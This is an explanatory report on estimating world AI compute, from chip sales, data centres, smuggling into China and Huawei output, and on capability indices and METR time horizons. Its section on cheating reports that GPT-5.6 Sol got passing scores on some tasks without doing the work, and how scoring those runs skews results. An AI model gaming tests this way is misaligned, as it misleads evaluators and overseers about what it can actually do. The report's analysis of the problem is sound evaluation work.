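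The evidence for other manufacturers is thinner. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts, then divides it by an estimated price to get the number of chips. It bases that price on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei it relies on outside analysts, and it warns that its intervals shouldn't be taken "too literally". It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. The top of most of Epoch AI's intervals is about twice the bottom.

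Each company's share of AI chip sales depends heavily on whether one counts chips or compute. Nvidia sold about 38% of the AI chips in Epoch AI's data for that quarter, but 61% of the compute, measured in H100-equivalents. Huawei sold about 7% of the chips and 3% of the compute.

### Checking sales against factory output

Chip production provides separate evidence of how many AI chips exist. Factories print processors on discs of silicon called wafers, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the processor quickly. Advanced wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in short supply since 2023, so the quantities available limit how many AI chips anyone could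 have made.

To check its estimates of chip sales, Epoch AI calculates how much wafer capacity, packaging and memory the chips sold by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would have needed, and compares the result with estimates of world supply. The calculation allows for unsold stock and the weeks between production and sale. For 2025 as a whole, the chips needed more packaging than the world produced in almost none of the simulations, and more memory than the world produced in about 5% of them.

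This check would probably have caught a very large overestimate of sales, but it would not catch an underestimate, because the method assigns any leftover supply to a category called "other", which includes phone makers, stockpiles and unused capacity. The check also isn't fully independent, since it starts from Epoch AI's own sales figures. The size of the leftover supply can still be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's high-bandwidth memory went to "other", which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect.

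### Counting from the ground

Epoch AI tracks large data centres, using satellite images and permits to estimate their computing power, electricity use and construction dates. Almost all the electricity a data centre consumes ends up as heat, so analysts can roughly estimate how much power it can use from the cooling equipment visible on or beside the building. Permits can show the size of planned buildings or backup generators before any chips arrive.

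An analyst needs to know which chips a data centre contains to estimate its computing power from its power capacity. The data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI estimates its computing power at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. Amazon's Trainium2 chip has a rated power of 500 watts, so each one needs about a kilowatt, and the site could run about 1.1 million of them. At 0.67 H100-equivalents each, they would provide about 740,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The same site filled with Nvidia's B300s would provide nearly a million. Even an accurate estimate of power from satellite images can therefore leave the computing power uncertain by a third or more.

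Counting individual AI systems covers much less of the world's computing capacity than counting chip sales does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 AI systems that Epoch AI researchers compiled from public data for 2019 to 2025. According to *Epoch AI*, a news brief by Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI's documentation puts the dataset's coverage at 10% to 20% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters. The brief wrongly applies that percentage to Epoch AI's estimate of how fast world computing capacity is growing, but Epoch AI calculated that rate from its sales data, which covers most AI chips.

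Coverage of China is even weaker. A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note that uses the cluster data treats the Chinese figures as lower-bound estimates because they include only verified systems, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information. The 15% share for China that Epoch AI once published from cluster data would be too low if the dataset misses Chinese clusters more often than American ones, even if the individual entries are accurate.

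Counting planned sites can make estimates too high. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža, cites Epoch AI's data to claim that ten countries control clusters with the computing power of 79 million H100s. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world was just over 15 million. The article doesn't explain the difference, but it most likely included clusters that companies have announced but not yet built.

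### Doubling every seven months or every nine

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, with an interval of six to eight months. In October, it reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months, which seems to conflict with the January rate.

Epoch AI also calculated the seven-month figure from quarterly sales, although its headline refers to total capacity. Both figures therefore measure growth in the number of chips added each quarter, not in the stock of all chips in existence. They differ mainly because they cover different years. The January calculation included 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The October calculation began in 2024, and sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since then.

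The stock of AI chips can grow at a different rate from sales. The rows in Epoch AI's January data add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents sold from the start of 2022 to September 2024, and about 16.5 million by September 2025, a 3.3-fold increase in the stock. Quarterly sales grew about 2.9-fold over the same year, from 1.4 million to 3.9 million. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing quickly for a while, because recent sales are still large compared with everything sold before. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock would gradually fall to the same rate.

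Officials comparing what two countries can train today need to know the stock of chips, while those planning electricity supply need the flow of new chips. The chips in Epoch AI's data for July to September 2025 have a combined rated power of about 2.1 gigawatts, so data centres would need about 4.2 gigawatts to run them. Epoch AI notes that part of the slowdown may be a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

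Another seven-month figure describes only the largest single data centre. The largest had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when it was Colossus 1, and 300,000 in June 2025. This figure is a better guide to the largest possible training run than to the world's total.

### When the unit changes the answer

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running code and reading the results. Both figures use Epoch AI's chip sales data, but the larger one also uses Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

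The speed of memory and of the connections between chips matters because of how a model generates text. It produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data on the text so far, which grows large when an agent has been working for an hour. The arithmetic for one token is quick by comparison, so the processor often waits for data. A large model is also spread over many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Faster memory and connections can therefore let chips with the same peak speed serve many more agents.

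Counting chips in H100-equivalents misses improvements in memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, but Epoch AI's sales data counts each as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If a company replaced its B200s with the same number of B300s, its total in H100-equivalents would stay about the same.

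Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 suggests that the average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as useful for agents within a year. Officials might expect the unit to stay fixed, and the change may not apply equally to every country. A measure of inference capacity would probably give more weight to China's H20s, which have fast memory, but it would also favour the newest Nvidia systems, most of which are in the United States. A government that wants to know how many agents a rival could run should ask for country shares of inference capacity, which may differ from shares of H100-equivalents.

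The H100-equivalent remains a reasonable unit for pre-training, which depends more on sustained arithmetic. It is less suitable for estimating how many AI agents a company could run.

### Which countries have the chips

Epoch AI's newest dataset, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production, indicates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses the same data, the American share was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower.

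The cumulative American share thus understates how fast the United States is adding compute now. China's cumulative share is about twice Epoch AI's figure for compute owned by Chinese companies, which excludes smuggled chips. Those chips could explain much of the gap, since Epoch AI's median estimate of them is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Customs categories cover ordinary servers as well as those with AI chips, so analysts have to judge how much of each shipment was AI hardware. They then convert the value of that hardware into a number of chips, so errors in the assumed price affect the result too. A chip may also serve users outside the country where it is located. ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's compute is rented abroad, and import data counts those chips in other countries.

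Most governments instead want to know whether their own companies and researchers can get AI compute within their borders. The OECD has developed a method for assessing this, but it covers only public cloud compute, meaning chips that any customer can rent. It uses the information cloud providers publish for customers about where their data centres are and which chips each one offers. Researchers at the University of Oxford have mapped AI compute in a similar way. According to Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, they found that only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI models, and that 24 of these countries have chips suited to training advanced models.

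Anyone can repeat this approach, and it covers countries too small to appear in most chip estimates. But it shows only whether chips are available, not how many there are. A location with a thousand chips looks the same as one with a hundred thousand, because cloud providers don't normally publish the number. The approach also leaves out data centres that companies build for themselves, so Colossus 1 would not have counted when xAI opened it to train its own models, even though it was the largest AI data centre in the world. It leaves out national supercomputers for researchers too, which matters most in countries where public laboratories own much of the AI hardware.

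Chips in a public cloud aren't necessarily available to local users. Foreign customers may already have reserved them, and the provider is often a foreign company subject to its own government's export rules. A country can therefore have AI compute by the OECD's measure while its own researchers wait for access.

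## Compute with no public record: smuggled chips, servers rented abroad and Chinese production

Analysts have to estimate the number of smuggled chips by extrapolating from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public attempt, estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's computing power, and at the upper end more than half.

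### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI divides chip smuggling into diversion, when a chip leaves the legal supply chain outside China, and resale, when it then changes hands inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so estimates of either one should give about the same total.

Epoch AI compiled a database of chip diversion cases alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers (141,000 H100-equivalents) to a company in Southeast Asia that sent them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips (111,000 H100-equivalents) in its data centres than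 it had imported.

The figures for Supermicro and Megaspeed are both uncertain. Prosecutors specify only $510 million of Supermicro servers that reached China, although they allege that most of the total did. Epoch AI therefore counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion for Supermicro, and between zero and 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. It also discounts all the allegations by about 20%, in case some are false or exaggerated. Taking the middle of each range and applying the discount gives about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

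The next step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. The total is 1.5 million if that share is 10%, 600,000 if it is 25% (Epoch AI's median) and 190,000 if it is 80%. Epoch AI's full calculation for diversion gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so this one assumption can account for nearly all of the interval's width.

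Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the rate is 15% or 50%. The study also gives two upper limits for the rate, 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. Using 60% would raise its smallest total from 190,000 to about 250,000.

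Two cases make up so much of the database that one piece of news can change the total substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro charges. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes mixed evidence on Megaspeed since then. Nvidia's audit located about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported, but Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. However, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Megaspeed's former chair helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, some of which may have been Megaspeed's. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

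### Counting the dealers, and the simulation

Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. These ranges give a total of about 8,000 to 1.8 million chips, but both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

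A Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely each total is. The analyst first decides which values of each input are plausible and how probable they are. A computer then picks a value for each input at random, calculates the total and repeats this many thousands of times. One round might have 60 dealers selling 1,000 chips each, for a total of 60,000, and the next might have 120 dealers selling 5,000 each, for 600,000. The median is the middle total, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The simulation adds no evidence beyond the analyst's assumptions, so if the assumed sales per dealer are wrong, the interval will be wrong too.

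The width of the interval also depends on how the random picks are linked. Picking each dealer's sales separately would make the range of totals too narrow, because busy and quiet dealers would largely cancel out, while picking one figure for all of them would make it too wide. Epoch AI therefore modelled dealers as sharing good and bad years but also differing from one another. It then scaled the result up, because it assumes that dealers handle only about 82% of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

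Epoch AI then averaged the simulated totals from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the interval because an overestimate on one side often offsets an underestimate on the other. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated, and some probably aren't. Five small cases appear in both lists. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of chips entered China illegally in about three months of 2025, and it often mentioned Supermicro servers. Epoch AI can't tell how many of those chips came from the scheme in the indictment.

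If the two sides shared all their errors, the combined interval would be about 200,000 to 1.9 million. They don't, because the biggest guess is the detection rate on one side and sales per dealer on the other. Epoch AI's published interval is therefore probably only somewhat too narrow.

### Other estimates of smuggling

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

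ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024, added its own simulation for 2025 and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method of counting dealers. The three estimates are close partly because they share data or methods, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. They are also closer on the number of chips than on compute. Epoch AI's cumulative chip count is about 23% higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47% higher, mainly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the faster Blackwell generation.

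Counting only documented chips gives a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in the purchase records of Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months. It also found 50 suspicious shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, which would be about 500 chips at $25,000 each. Together, these come to roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS acknowledges that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. They are useful as evidence of how the chips travel, but are almost no help in estimating how many there are.

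SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has a much higher estimate. It believes that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Tom's Hardware calculates that this could mean 1.5 million B200s (about 3.8 million H100-equivalents) or 2.1 million H200s (about 2.1 million H100-equivalents). These figures would fall by about half if the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres and not just the chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate also dates from November 2026, so it may include most of a year that Epoch AI's doesn't. Without SemiAnalysis's chip count or method, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is real.

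Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Chinese and Malaysian customs records for April 2024 to June 2025 differ by $3.2 billion, though Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cautions that this doesn't prove smuggling. Chinese customs may have a record of the trade because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so importers have less to hide. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may already be in Epoch AI's database, so this figure can't be added to the database's total.

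The low prices in the trade data are a reason for caution. China recorded $80,000 to $150,000 per server, but 30 AI servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth about $400,000 each, according to figures in Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The trade data may therefore include many cheaper servers, or importers may have declared low values.

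### Servers rented abroad

These totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, because the chips never enter China. In early 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Together the drives held 4.8 million gigabytes of training data. The engineers planned to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China, according to Fortune (2025).

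In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated rented compute at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up ranges for known projects, such as a large ByteDance cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, and multiplied the sum to allow for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It doubted that China could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection seems weak, since most of the traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data centre, and some engineers have carried their data by plane.

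Renting was widely understood to be legal when Epoch AI published its study. The rules banned exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS now maintains that the ban has covered renting since 2023. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if a data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. Licence applications should give BIS much more information about large rentals, but the public may learn less because companies that used to rent openly now have a reason to hide it.

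### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei has published its plans for future chips, but analysts have to estimate how many it makes. Epoch AI starts from high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, and works out how many of Huawei's Ascend chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | Press report of Huawei's plans |
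| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | Stockpile minus estimated past use |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | Analysts' figures on factory capacity |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | Unusual revenue at two distributors |

The total is 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output.

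Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips Huawei could still make from stockpiled foreign memory is sensitive to the share of the stockpile Huawei received. Chinese firms stored about 13 million stacks, each holding 16 gigabytes, before US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 166 million gigabytes. It subtracts about 122 million for the chips Huawei had already made, including those lost to faults in packaging. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 chips, but that number would fall to 150,000 if Huawei had received 70% of the stockpile. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips to its 280,000 because smuggled memory probably replaced part of the stockpile in 2025, though it calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative.

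Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output are close, with Epoch AI estimating 800,000 chips and the market research firm IDC counting about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware. Both are nearer to Nvidia's forecast of one million than to the 200,000 advanced chips that Lutnick said China could make. But much of Huawei's production used foreign components, so the figures don't show what China could make alone. For 2026, Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from a report of Huawei's plans.

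An estimate based on factory capacity gives a far higher ceiling. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies (individual pieces of silicon) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascend processors. Each of Huawei's current chips needs two dies. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because a processor is of little use without memory. A government that wants to know how quickly Huawei could expand should therefore watch memory production first.

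### What would narrow the ranges

Random inspections would replace a guess at the detection rate, borrowed from tax evasion, with a measured share of missing chips. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from Nvidia's foreign sales and check whether those chips are where the buyers claim. Serial numbers can also help trace chips found in China. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the server maker Gigabyte used them to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. The customer's name is not public, and the trace doesn't explain how the rack got from that customer to China.

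Audits can be fooled, however. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants used substitute servers and moved identification labels to deceive inspectors. Sellers also have a conflict of interest when they audit their own customers. A New York Times investigation, published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed after Nvidia had put the company on a list of blocked customers. Government inspectors would be more independent, but they need the host country's permission and enough staff.

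CNAS proposes software that lets owners prove their chips aren't in China. This would cover far more chips than inspectors could visit, but a chip that fails to respond may be broken or offline rather than smuggled. Older chips might never get the software, and some foreign buyers would object to hardware that reports its location to an American company.

CNAS also wants sellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by Harithas, proposes adding approved carriers, tagged shipments and reports of missing deliveries. These records would show where a chip left the legal market, but they would burden honest sellers, and smugglers could still lie, as with the servers seized in Malaysia, which were declared as electric components. The whistleblower rewards CNAS proposes would bring more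 cases to light, but analysts would then have to raise their assumed detection rate to avoid mistaking better detection for more smuggling.

ChinaTalk favours requiring cloud companies that rent out chips to identify their customers and report Chinese ones. It acknowledges objections over customers' privacy and the legal risk to cloud companies.

The weights of published models might also contain traces of the type of chip that trained them. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who claims that they do and that four Chinese laboratories used Blackwells. Other researchers would need to confirm the method. Even if it works, it can't distinguish a Blackwell smuggled into Shanghai from one rented in Malaysia.

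## Trends in what AI systems can do

Researchers have to test AI models to find out what they can do, because chip counts only show how much computing a country can put into AI. Epoch AI finds that a benchmark usually saturates within one to three years, meaning the best models score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Tracking progress for longer requires combining results from many benchmarks, but few models have been tested on all of them.

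### One score from many incomplete results

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks to compare AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Two models that have never been run on the same benchmark can be compared if each shares benchmarks with a third model.

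Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the expected score rises above that as models improve. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

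| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that scored 72% on ARC-AGI and was not tested on WeirdML would therefore have an estimated ECI of about 150, as would a model that scored 59% on WeirdML and was not tested on ARC-AGI. Around that level, ARC-AGI gives a more precise estimate, because an error of five percentage points would shift it by just over one ECI point, compared with two and a half for WeirdML. But ARC-AGI saturates sooner. By the formula, a model with an ECI of 165 should score 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML.

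Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the recorded scores at the same time, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Stewart reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, has 169. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

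### The revision of November 2026

An ECI score has an error margin because it comes from a limited number of test results. In a table from before the revision, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161 and 162.5, each with a 90% interval about six points wide. The overlapping intervals showed that the models' order was uncertain, but they didn't give the probability that one model was ahead of another.

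Epoch AI's new Bayesian method starts with a very wide range of possible capabilities for each model, then calculates which combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes are plausible given the recorded scores. A standard run produces 4,000 combinations, each with a capability value for every model. A model's ECI score is the average of its 4,000 values, and their spread gives its 90% interval. Epoch AI can compare two models by counting the combinations in which one has the higher capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists these direct comparisons and better-justified intervals as the method's benefits.

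Epoch AI now estimates a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A league table would rank Astra above both without showing this difference in confidence, and officials should hesitate to base a policy on a 72% probability. Epoch AI's revision changed the scores themselves by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

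The 99% figure holds only if a single number can represent a model's capability and Epoch AI's benchmarks measure it well. A rival index gives the same two models equal scores. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the testing company Artificial Analysis published three versions of its Intelligence Index within about a week in September 2026, during which neither model changed. In the first version, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61. Artificial Analysis then dropped GPQA Diamond, which had saturated, and added new tests, and the lead shrank to 57 against 55. Three days later it added two more tests, and both models scored 53.

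The statistical distribution that Epoch AI uses can't produce exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects to this choice's influence on the final score in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice could matter because, under the formula, a model on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope has to be 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty to have an expected score of 99.9%, but only 22 points above it for 99%. Results on other benchmarks limit the effect on the final score.

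Developers can also distort an index. Some scores come from companies' own reports, which may include only flattering results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and adds results from independent leaderboards. It cannot fully correct for developers tuning their models to particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

A single score also hides large differences between skills. Fable 5.2 beat Astra by about four percentage points on a coding benchmark, ten on a test of business workflows and 35 on a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat both on the business test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Epoch AI study behind the index, describes the work as "just an early attempt".

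### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier for officials to picture than an ECI score because its unit is hours of skilled human work. METR first pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Because this leaves out people who failed, a task that many people fail looks shorter than it would if everyone had kept going until they finished.

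METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve has the same shape as the one in the ECI, with the logarithm of task length in place of benchmark difficulty.

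Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours, because four is midway between one and 16 on a logarithmic scale. Its 80% horizon is one hour, which matters more to anyone who needs dependable work. Neither figure measures how long the model itself takes, which may be minutes.

METR's original study found that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

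### Three doubling times from one dataset

METR calculates a doubling time by plotting models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. The result depends on how far back the data goes. In January 2026, METR's estimate was 196 days using all models since 2019, 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using models since 2024 (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just over five hours at the time, and the three rates give very different forecasts of the horizon a comparable model would have a year later.

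| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A five-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 86 hours |

Progress probably sped up, since the ECI also rose faster once developers had reasoning models. But a trend line that starts in 2024 is fitted to fewer models, so one or two unusual estimates can change its slope. The 89-day rate describes the recent past best, although it is also the riskiest to extrapolate several years ahead.

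The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new set of tasks and new software for running them, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, but METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The trend became steeper because the estimates fell for the earlier models and rose for the later ones.

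Epoch AI's index gives a similar rate. At the index's launch, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 130 days. This is weak confirmation of METR's 131 days, because the conversion came from comparing the index with METR's horizons.

### When the tasks run out, or the model cheats

METR's estimates for the strongest models have very wide intervals. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours, with a central estimate of about 12. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

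The noise comes mostly from a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so a single task changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. If a model solves nearly everything in the set, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate to estimate it.

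OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a different problem in June 2026. It cheated on some tasks, meaning that it got a passing score without doing the work as intended. METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's 50% horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four runs are left out and 70% if they count as successes. The 50% horizon is then below, equal to or above the length of these tasks, respectively. When the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a change of this size moves the 50% point a long way.

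METR regards none of the three figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. The third figure comes closer to measuring how often the model can satisfy the scoring program, which is useful for safety but is a poor measure of useful work.

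METR appears not to have published a time horizon for any later model, including Fable 5.2, which it and other outside organisations, among them the UK AI Security Institute, tested before release. Other researchers have the same difficulty with their own tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the study's 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the researchers found that the usual curve fitted less well. They say they need new, longer tasks.

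### Faults in the tests

Some of the best-known benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had checks that rejected correct solutions. They make up 16% of the benchmark, so a very good programmer could lose up to 16 points because of faulty checks, and a model that scores well above 84% may have learned what those checks require.

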